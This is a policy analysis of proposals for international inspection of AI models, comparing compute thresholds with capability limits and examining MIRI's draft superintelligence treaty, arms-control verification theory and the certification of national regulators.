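# International inspection of AI models for prohibited capabilities, and what it costs states in sovereignty

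## What inspectors would test, and why states object

International inspection of AI models is a proposed form of arms control. States would report their most advanced AI systems to an international body, whose staff would test them and decide whether any exceeded an agreed level of ability. The idea appears mostly in proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No treaty has yet created such a body. The closest precedents are in nuclear, chemical and conventional arms control, where states have sometimes refused inspection even when they had nothing forbidden to hide.

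### Models, weights and capability evaluations

A current AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively simple program that uses them to turn inputs into outputs. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Developers set these through an automated training process rather than writing the model's behaviour by hand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress that the resulting models are opaque, and that nobody can say with certainty how one would act in situations unlike its training. An inspector therefore cannot learn what a model can do by reading its weights, and someone has to run the model and give it tasks.

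The weights are also a computer file that is small for its value. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but anyone who copies the file can run the finished model on a few.

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to find out what it can do. Black-box testers can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box testers can also examine the weights and internal workings. A model's performance depends heavily on elicitation (the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out its best performance), and competent testers can disagree about the result.

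Scores from different tests can be put on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits an ability number C to each of 179 models and a difficulty number D to each of 38 standard tests, so that a model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)). σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α measures how sharply scores on that test respond to ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has an ability of 1.60, and its GPT-5 has 2.65. A treaty could in principle forbid any model above a chosen number. But a single number hides specialisation. Several of Anthropic's models, for example, did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Particular abilities, such as automating AI research, would matter most for a ban on superintelligence.

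### Capability limits and compute thresholds

A capability limit is a level of ability, measured by tests, that a treaty forbids any model to exceed. A compute threshold applies to the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Governments have so far preferred compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses these figures alongside the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which tie precautions to capability. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, using compute as a proxy for capability.

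Compute is practical to inspect because it depends on chips, which are expensive, specialised and countable, and because inspectors can check it before training finishes. But the same amount of compute yields a more capable model every year, as developers find better methods and better data. Ho and colleagues express this as C = k log F + b, where C is the model's ability, F is training compute, k is the gain in ability from scaling up compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models and found b rising by 0.297 a year at the frontier. By these estimates, a developer aiming at a fixed level of ability needs only about a sixth as much compute each year (a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168)).

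Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a model trained at the limit two years later would match one that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations at signing, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Models trained with a fixed amount of compute still gain about 0.3 units of ability a year, so they would cover the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in roughly three and a half years without any growth in compute.

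These figures are uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the yearly saving between a factor of 1 (no progress) and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a factor of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and attributes the spread to undisclosed training budgets and to tests that models outgrow within a year or two. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how much less compute later models need to reach a level that others had already attained.

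Another objection is that much of what looks like better methods may be a by-product of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, and frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If much of the progress does depend on scale, a treaty that froze compute would also slow the erosion of its own threshold. But the finding about the two innovations rests on experiments at up to 10¹⁸ operations, extrapolated to 10²³, and it leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI suspects account for a large share of the gains.

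Developers can also get around a compute threshold without any new discovery. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving the finished model more computing time on each problem. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning and computation during use now matter more, relative to initial training, than they did when legislators chose their thresholds.

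A treaty could respond by repeatedly lowering its threshold or by restricting research that makes training more efficient. Barnett expects any lasting ban to need both. But each lower threshold brings smaller computing sites under surveillance, and research is hard to police. A capability limit does not have to change as training methods improve, because it covers any model that can do the forbidden thing, however the developer made it.

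Capability testing comes late, because testers can examine a model only once it exists, and by then copies may exist too. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem. A capability limit therefore works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. *Beyond Training* gives compute much the same role, as a way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

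### What an inspecting body would need

To enforce a capability limit, the body would need a declared model, meaning one the state has reported to it, and some assurance that the file it tests is the one the state uses. It would need enough access to bring out the model's full ability, since a weak test could pass a dangerous model. It would also need authority to rule on the result. Otherwise, a state that disliked a score could keep running the model while disputing the testers' methods indefinitely.

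Testing declared models does not find hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates the search for undeclared computing sites from the monitoring of known ones, and argues that the search would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, built from public sources, covers sites with only 15% of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, though other records link most of the rest to an owner.

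Inspection is difficult partly because a state can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, but cannot prove in the same way that it has no secret project. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests narrowing this gap by having inspectors establish roughly how many chips a country owns and what most of them are doing, which would leave few for secret work. This helps against a large hidden training run, but much less against a stolen or undeclared model running on a handful of chips.

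### What inspection costs a state

A state that accepts inspection loses some sovereignty, meaning control over its secrets, its territory or its decisions. This loss takes four forms, and a procedure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

States object that inspections could expose military secrets. A model that plans air strikes contains information about how its owner would conduct them, and a tester could learn where it performs badly, which an enemy could use. Harack and colleagues note that a list of chip locations, which would help inspectors check compliance, would also help an attacker choose targets.

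States object that inspection could expose model weights and trade secrets to theft. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied, so an inspector with access to the weights might leave with it. A hacker who breaks into the inspectorate's computers might also steal it. Details of training methods and data have commercial value too, and the owner is usually a private company whose rivals may be based in the inspecting countries.

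States also object to having foreign officials inside national sites, because inspectors who never touch a model still learn a building's layout, its routines and the names of its staff. Barnett expects that some states will refuse inspectors at military data centres. Classified research programmes pose the same problem, even for a state that has none, because other states would want proof of that.

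A government that accepts an outside ruling on its compliance gives up the final say and can lose a dispute about its own conduct. It loses this sovereignty even if the test leaks no information. A national veto would preserve the government's final say, but the other parties would then have little reason to rely on the result.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain how such costs can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Arms are expensive, so rivals should prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power and saves money. A state can dispel the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for the lack of deals, by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often decline to do this.

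In their model, one state may arm in secret, and a rival may respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. A deal saves both of them these costs, and the rival can use the savings, S, to reward the first state for staying unarmed. Cheating costs k and succeeds in any period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring catches it with probability τ. The state will keep its word when

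δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ discounts the future and G is the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, because the rival finds out either when the new arms appear or when monitoring detects the attempt. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Solving for τ gives a floor, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The floor is higher when a state can arm quickly or when the new arms would matter a great deal.

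Sometimes spies and satellites alone make detection likely enough to meet the floor, and the states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the state that might cheat has to open up, which also improves its rival's prospects in a war or an arms race. Without that side effect, the parties could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, by adding inspections until detection was likely enough. But past some level of access, the rival does better by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal. This ceiling on τ is the security requirement.

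States can agree to inspections only if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the maximum they can accept without exposing too much. If monitoring must catch 70% of violations to deter cheating, but anything above 50% exposes too much, negotiating over the number of visits won't help. Both states will keep arming, although both would prefer to stop.

The two authors cite the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and journalists could follow the work, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspection, because conscripts and civilian aircraft could quickly become military forces. Britain resisted, fearing that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks of war material were, which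 the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s come closer to an experiment, because the adversaries and the weapons stayed the same while the procedure changed. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, negotiators confined the intrusive inspections to one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987. The sensor does not fully explain the agreement, because the Soviet leadership had also come to suspect that its military was hiding incompetence more than protecting secrets.

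Coe and Vaynman's remaining case is Iraq. After suspending its weapons programmes, Iraq obstructed inspectors because the suspect sites also housed Saddam Hussein's personal security. Together the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very large arms races, but the figure does not measure how much arming it caused. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a treaty only because inspections strong enough to satisfy them would be unsafe to accept.

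The trade-off is worse when inspection must be more intrusive and when it could expose other secrets. AI looks unpromising on both counts. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and inspection would expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. They argue that nuclear inspection was less risky for states because a visit to a power reactor revealed little about conventional forces.

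Part of this argument does not apply to a capability limit that covers every model, because inspectors would only need to find out whether a model was too capable, not whether it was military or civilian. Inspections could still expose neighbouring secrets, but Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about avoiding this. A procedure that proved compliance and revealed nothing else would remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy, and they think a few years of serious work could produce something close to that for computation in data centres. Their plan relies on a mutually verified data centre, a site where rival states have each checked the hardware and software. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that effective verification can avoid disclosing the algorithms and data.

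Coe and Vaynman also suggest an institutional remedy, a third party that sees everything but reports only whether the state has complied. Both sides would have to trust it to announce any violation it found and to keep everything else from their enemies. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to fill this role, but American intelligence reportedly penetrated their teams.

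## The MIRI draft agreement: testing under a US-Chinese council

The most detailed text for an AI inspectorate is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the precedents for each and on alternative choices. The United States and China would lead, other states would join them, and the two countries would be the initial members of an Executive Council. The council would oversee a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which would coordinate the monitoring of computing sites and test new models. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the text soon. They leave many details to unwritten annexes and list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks.

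### A capability definition and compute limits

Article II defines superintelligence as any AI so superhuman in its thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This resembles a capability limit, but no inspector could test a model against it directly, because the only conclusive proof would be the model destroying humanity.

The rules that inspectors could enforce therefore concern compute. States may not permit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, may not exceed 10²³ operations, a limit that Scher and colleagues intend for models that predate the agreement. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10²⁴ run at around a million dollars.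 The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the 10²⁴ limit allows.

If a developer exceeds the limits without the CTB's authorisation, the parties must presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. So a state accused of an oversized run could not clear itself by showing that the resulting model was mediocre.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so they are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

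Scaling laws, the best forecasting method available, relate the compute used in training to how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They do not reliably predict the model's abilities, such as whether it can automate AI research. They also hold only while training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore describes its threshold as a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with 10²⁴ operations and the methods available when the agreement begins. New models are tested partly to check whether that gamble is still reasonable.

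### One declared training run

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a model with 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit. Its chips are already in a facility that Brazil has declared to the CTB, as the draft requires for any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Before the run starts, Brazil must give the CTB an estimate of the compute, all the training code and access to all the training data. CTB staff would read the data under supervision, at the facility or through a secure channel, with a log of what they open and safeguards against copying. Scher and colleagues expect that the data could include health records, trade secrets or classified material. The CTB can refuse the run if Brazil does not show it enough. It can also approve in advance a set of small changes that the company might make during the run.

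American and Chinese inspectors then have to approve the run in writing, at the facility. They check that the code uses only methods on the CTB's whitelist. The whitelist helps enforce a separate ban on research into better training methods, since an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had broken the ban. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes, and the draft does not require them to give reasons. Brazil could complain through the general dispute procedure, but the same two governments would decide it. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.

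While the model trains, the CTB can monitor the run and request checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through. It can also request the finished model. With the weights, the CTB could do white-box testing. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex.

If the monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the CTB can order the company to pause the run until it considers it safe to continue, and can do the same for a whole class of similar runs. This is the closest the draft comes to enforcing a capability limit, but the draft does not specify which tests count, what score is worrisome or how sure the CTB has to be. The CTB would also have little time to decide. The Brazilian run would take about 28 hours on 1,000 H100 chips, according to Scher and colleagues' figures. The CTB could interrupt a run that short only if it tested checkpoints within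 hours.

Article XIII allows the CTB to require evaluations once training ends. CTB officials would conduct them at CTB facilities or at a monitored cluster. Other governments may learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results, but they do not receive the model unless its owner agrees. The CTB's Director-General can release more, even to the public, if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

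### What the test results can change

The evaluations in Article XIII are meant to show whether the compute thresholds, the cluster size states must declare, chip monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research need revising. They have no pass mark. Scher and colleagues expect some progress in training methods to continue despite the ban, and they note that a new prompting method could make an old model much better at an important task. If models trained with 10²² operations began to do what had previously taken 10²³, the CTB would have grounds to lower the thresholds. The Director-General can lower them immediately when delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

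This helps with future models more than with the one being tested. Suppose the Brazilian model is alarmingly good at AI research. The CTB can pause only training, which is over. Brazil stayed within the compute limits, so it has not broken the agreement unless the model is already a superintelligence. No article expressly allows the CTB to order Brazil to delete the model or stop running it. The CTB can restrict how monitored chips operate, but only to verify that nobody is using them for prohibited activities. A treaty with a real capability limit would have to add rules for finished models that exceed it.

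The draft also leaves out existing models, which would matter most at the start, because Article XIII applies only to models from declared training or post-training. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The agreement would let people keep using these models. The CTB would have no express right to evaluate one unless it received substantial further training, even though it might be more capable than anything the agreement allows developers to train.

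Scher and colleagues tolerate this because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. By November, MIRI was citing anecdotal evidence that AI had begun to significantly speed up AI development inside companies. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could automate much of that work, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They expect this to require more invasive inspection.

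### From a suspicion to a ruling

Articles X and XI deal with suspected violations. Any party may raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can take it to the council. The council may ask the CTB to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

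A state can also request a challenge inspection without waiting for an explanation. The council has to approve it by consensus. The inspected state must then open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The inspected and requesting states choose the inspectors from lists that the CTB helps maintain, and both states must accept them. The inspectors may give the council only information relevant to the agreement. Each state can face at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

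These rules would work better for finding chips than for finding models. A state would struggle to empty a large data centre in a day while foreign officials watched the gates. But its operators could send a terabyte of model weights over a ten-gigabit network connection in about 13 minutes, and a vehicle search would miss it. Inspectors might therefore prove that a site contained undeclared chips without learning what its operators had made with them.

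The timetable is fast by diplomatic standards but slow compared with a large computing run. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in just under twelve days. Waiting five days for an explanation and one more for access would take half of that time, and the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision in between. Large sites should already be under continuous monitoring, so a run of this size would have to use chips that inspectors had failed to find or take place at a site whose operators had defeated the monitoring.

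Smaller violations are harder to find. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) conceded that small data centres and secret research would be difficult to verify, and that the United States and China might each "siphon a bit off to the side" once they knew inspectors were coming. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers the related risk that a covert developer might spread one training run over many computers.

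If the council finds a violation, it can require further monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. A government that rejected a CTB test result would have to use the same procedure. The CTB's experts could advise, but the draft doesn't set up a court or independent scientific panel, so the council would rule on technical disagreements as well as political ones.

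### A veto for the accused

The council can act only if all its members agree, and the draft does not require a member to recuse itself from its own case. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of a site on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement, by withholding consent. Excluding the accused state from the decision would not solve the problem, because on a council of two it would leave the rival as sole judge.

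Each member can also veto decisions of the CTB, apparently including an order to pause one of its own training runs. Either power can block a run before training begins by refusing to sign, but once training is under way, either can keep it going by vetoing a pause, and the draft gives inspectors no express right to withdraw their approval.

Other states have much less protection. If the United States and China agree, they can send inspectors to Brazil, for example, and find it in violation. They can also amend the agreement without Brazil's consent. Brazil could leave, but only after twelve months' notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

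Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because no such agreement would work without both powers, and each would insist on reaching its own conclusions about the other. A small council can also respond quickly when the technology changes. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly had each side verify the other's compliance, without an international body.

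A state that vetoed an inspection would deepen suspicion, and its rival would remain free to withdraw from the agreement or act on its own intelligence. The procedure would still have given both governments information and time to talk. But it offers no final ruling when the two powers disagree about each other, and capability testing is likely to produce such disagreements. Unlike a missile count, a model's score depends on the testers' skill at elicitation, so two governments could get different scores from the same model, and either could reject the other's result without having hidden anything.

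### Who sees the model

Two of the draft's rules about secrecy conflict. Article XIII bars states from gaining access to models they did not train, unless the owner permits it. Article X requires the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including monitoring data and inspection results, and forbids it to "filter or withhold information". The CTB can request the Brazilian company's weights under Article IV. If weights count as information, it would have to hand them to both countries, giving each access to the model.

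A lawyer might argue that the specific rule about models overrides the general rule about information. That reading would protect the weights but perhaps little else. Article IV also requires the CTB to share information about declared training runs with both powers. Detailed test results, including evidence of where a model performs badly, could still reach them. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes evaluation details as secret by default, which fits Article XIII but does not resolve the conflict with Article X. Negotiators could fix much of this problem by exempting weights, training data and raw test results from the sharing rule.

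The contradiction would do less harm at first than it might seem. Models below the limit cost little to train by frontier standards, and code that uses only whitelisted methods should contain few new techniques worth stealing. The data is more sensitive, because a company may have spent years collecting it or an army may have classified it.

The CTB would see nearly everything and pass what it learned to the United States and China, the two governments most able to exploit it. This makes it unlike the discreet third party that Coe and Vaynman suggested. Other states would bear most of the harm, since they would expose their own models without receiving the same information in return.

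### Military and intelligence sites

Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want foreign monitoring. Article VII therefore allows the CTB to treat computing sites differently according to how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. This is a form of managed access, although the draft does not specify what an agency could hide or what it would have to show instead.

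The concession covers only the monitoring of chips, and the rules for approving a training run contain no military exception. An intelligence agency that wanted to use more than 10²² operations to adapt a model to its own classified files would have to report the run and provide access to the files. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to be physically present to approve it. The CTB can authorise exceptions for activities that the Director-General considers safe, but its examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. If neither power would accept these terms for its own agencies, they would have to add a military exception, which a state could then use to hide the project that others feared.

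In principle, sites that cannot satisfy the CTB must switch off their AI hardware. The draft also allows chips with a remote switch that lets the council disable them if it cannot verify compliance, which would be a serious loss of control for any military that depends on them. But the United States and China could veto the use of these powers against themselves. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment may look unfair. In September 2025, the notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website had added "especially if the decision making around these processes is unbalanced". The November draft, which gives the two states control of the council, omits those words from its notes.

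### The consequences of a wrong finding

Article XII lets states take "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, who is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state needs credible evidence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. It should try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in emergencies or when time is short. It must also explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to treat an action that meets these conditions as aggression.

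No inspector has to confirm the evidence beforehand, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a judgement that its own strike was unjustified.

The presumption in Article II makes mistakes more dangerous. Suppose American intelligence concludes that an unauthorised Chinese run used 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, while China counts 0.9 × 10²⁴. MIRI acknowledges that the methods for counting operations are still ambiguous. On the American count, the parties must assume that China was trying to build superintelligence, which justifies Protective Actions. The proportionality requirement should rule out an air strike over such a small excess, but the United States would decide what was proportionate at the time, perhaps while fearing that the run was part of something larger.

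Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against a threat of this kind whether or not a treaty mentioned it. In their view, written rules make the threat of force a clearer deterrent and let the parties set limits on its use. That is a reasonable case for explicit rules, but such rules also make honest reporting riskier. States must give the CTB a register of the location and contents of every large chip cluster and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in a few declared places are easier to disable. A government that feared a mistaken accusation might welcome inspectors who could clear it, or might decide that its clusters would be safer hidden from its rivals.

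### The September 2025 version

The draft has changed little since November 2025. MIRI's May 2026 summary has the same thresholds, unanimous council and double approval on site. It describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", though it is hard to see how the council could be neutral in a dispute between its only two members. According to the summary, the council might never add other members. Scher and colleagues kept the thresholds and the council in the July 2026 conference version. MIRI's posts up to September 2026 cover verification methods and other follow-up work, not a new treaty text.

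The larger changes came before November. In September 2025, the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That draft has the same compute limits, the same deadlines for disputes and almost the same article on evaluations, but it gives the work to an International Superintelligence Agency, in which the United States and China have far less control.

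| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China, with room for others |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Approval of a declared training run | The agency decides; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
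| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation | The CTB shares it with the United States and China |
| Amendments | Any state can block them | The council decides by consensus |

Under the September rules, eight of the fifteen council members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over the objections of both governments. If the agency found that a declared run broke the treaty, it would give every party enough information to judge the finding for itself. Otherwise it would keep what it learned confidential. This arrangement is much closer to Coe and Vaynman's third party, and it avoids most of the conflict over secrecy in the November text.

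The September version also requires much more of the United States and China, the two states that any agreement needs most. They would have to trust an international staff with the weights of their companies' models, and accept that a majority made up mostly of countries without frontier AI could order a search of their military data centres. The November draft removes that requirement by giving both powers a veto, and shifts much of the loss of sovereignty to other states. Brazil's government might reasonably sign the September version and reject the November one, while the United States and China would have strong reasons to do the opposite.

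## Certifying national regulators instead of inspecting models

Both versions of the draft treaty would give foreign officials access to the model. Two other designs would leave most of the testing to the developer's home state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify national regulators and would not need to see a leading state's models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which public AI safety institutes would test large models and could require a pause in their development. Neither proposal was designed to enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence, although the second would stop any model that the institutes judged too dangerous.

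### How a state would earn its certificate

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards with national regulators and then certify states, not companies or models. To be certified, a state would have to put the standards into its own law and show that its regulator could enforce them.

The IAIO's suggested standards would require a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, any company training at that scale, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. MIRI's draft prohibits training above the same number of operations, whereas the IAIO's standards would let a national regulator approve it.

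Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It would describe the training procedure, data and hardware to Brazil's regulator. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would check that the run took place on the chips the company had named, and would set conditions for releasing the model, including protection against copying. IAIO staff would examine Brazil's laws, its regulator's capacity and probably whether the regulatory system achieved a defined set of outcomes, but would take no part in reviewing the model. If Brazil lacked the expertise, it could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, while keeping the power to punish them.

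If Brazil lost its certificate, other states' trade laws would bar products whose supply chains included Brazilian AI, and those states could stop selling Brazil advanced chips. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules permit this, because those rules allow restrictions for safety and essential security.

In a stricter version, a state could keep its own certificate only by imposing these restrictions on others. Each government would usually rather leave the effort of punishing a violator to the rest, but this rule would make punishment the default, and avoiding it would take effort. However, the arrangement would be harder to launch and could start to collapse if one large market left.

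Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can turn away a ship at port, but they cannot tell whether an engineer abroad used an uncertified model to design its cargo.

### The aviation and financial-crime precedents

The scheme borrows most from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how states oversee aviation and publishes the results. ICAO does not enforce its standards, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the European Union have related policies, so a government that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets has to comply. ICAO also helps states that fail. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey,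 Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to combat money laundering, goes further by assessing whether a state's laws work. It measures them against 11 intended outcomes and puts states with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. This is good evidence that outside assessment can change national rules, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering, because trends in money laundering are hard to measure, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, but better aircraft must explain much of this improvement.

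The trade penalty would be weakest against the states that matter most, the United States and China. American regulators can influence foreign airlines because those airlines need American passengers. But the United States and China are both large AI markets and leading AI suppliers, so a smaller country that banned their products might suffer more than they would.

### The case for starting with civilian AI

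Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They leave those systems out mainly because they expect the serious risks to arise first in private companies. They cite estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion by the US government.

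They also think civilian regulation is achievable sooner. Governments were already discussing domestic rules in 2023, and aviation and shipping offered working examples, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Waiting for a military agreement would leave the companies unregulated. Civilian rules could also prepare the way for military ones, since regulators would gain practice in monitoring and armed forces rely on civilian technology.

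This argument is about what to do first. Trager and colleagues consider military AI an urgent problem too, and warn that competing armed forces may take greater risks than competing companies.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the conditional treaty in a November 2024 essay in Time. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, would decide when AI had reached that point.

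Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the nonprofit, developed this into a list of provisions. Regulation would begin at a compute threshold, which the institutes would set and revise. Scholefield and colleagues do not choose a number, but the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with full or partial white-box access. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's information security, including protection against theft of the weights. They could also audit its governance, meaning its risk management procedures and whether its staff take safety seriously. The institutes might also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below a set level.

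The developer would have to convince the institutes that its model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If it could not, its government would have to make sure development paused. This requirement, like the CTB's power to pause a training run, comes close to a capability limit. Scholefield and colleagues attach no specific penalty to a failed security or governance audit.

The treaty still lacks a pass mark. The *Time* essay suggests keeping the risk of losing control below, say, 0.002% a year, which it describes as the standard for nuclear reactors. Testers would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence from experience alone. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has a comparable method for AI. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations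 cannot certify a system as safe.

It is also unclear who would settle a disagreement between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues give the network of institutes authority to pause development but leave enforcement to each state. If the American institute approved an American model and the Chinese institute objected, no voting rule or court would decide between them. Scholefield and colleagues also don't specify a penalty for a government that refused to order a pause, though they consider trade and a share in AI's benefits promising incentives to join.

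### What foreigners would see

Certification would expose the least information. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. Foreign auditors would learn how a leading state supervises its developers, but would not handle weights, training data or code.

Setting the standards could still expose some secrets. To set a sensible compute threshold, the IAIO would need to know how efficient training had become, and a state whose company had found a tenfold improvement would not want to reveal it. A regulator could estimate efficiency from a model's compute and test scores without learning the method. A state could also recommend a threshold without explaining why. For more sensitive information, Trager and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which restricts national intelligence reports to a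 few staff and punishes leaks. They still expect states to withhold some information.

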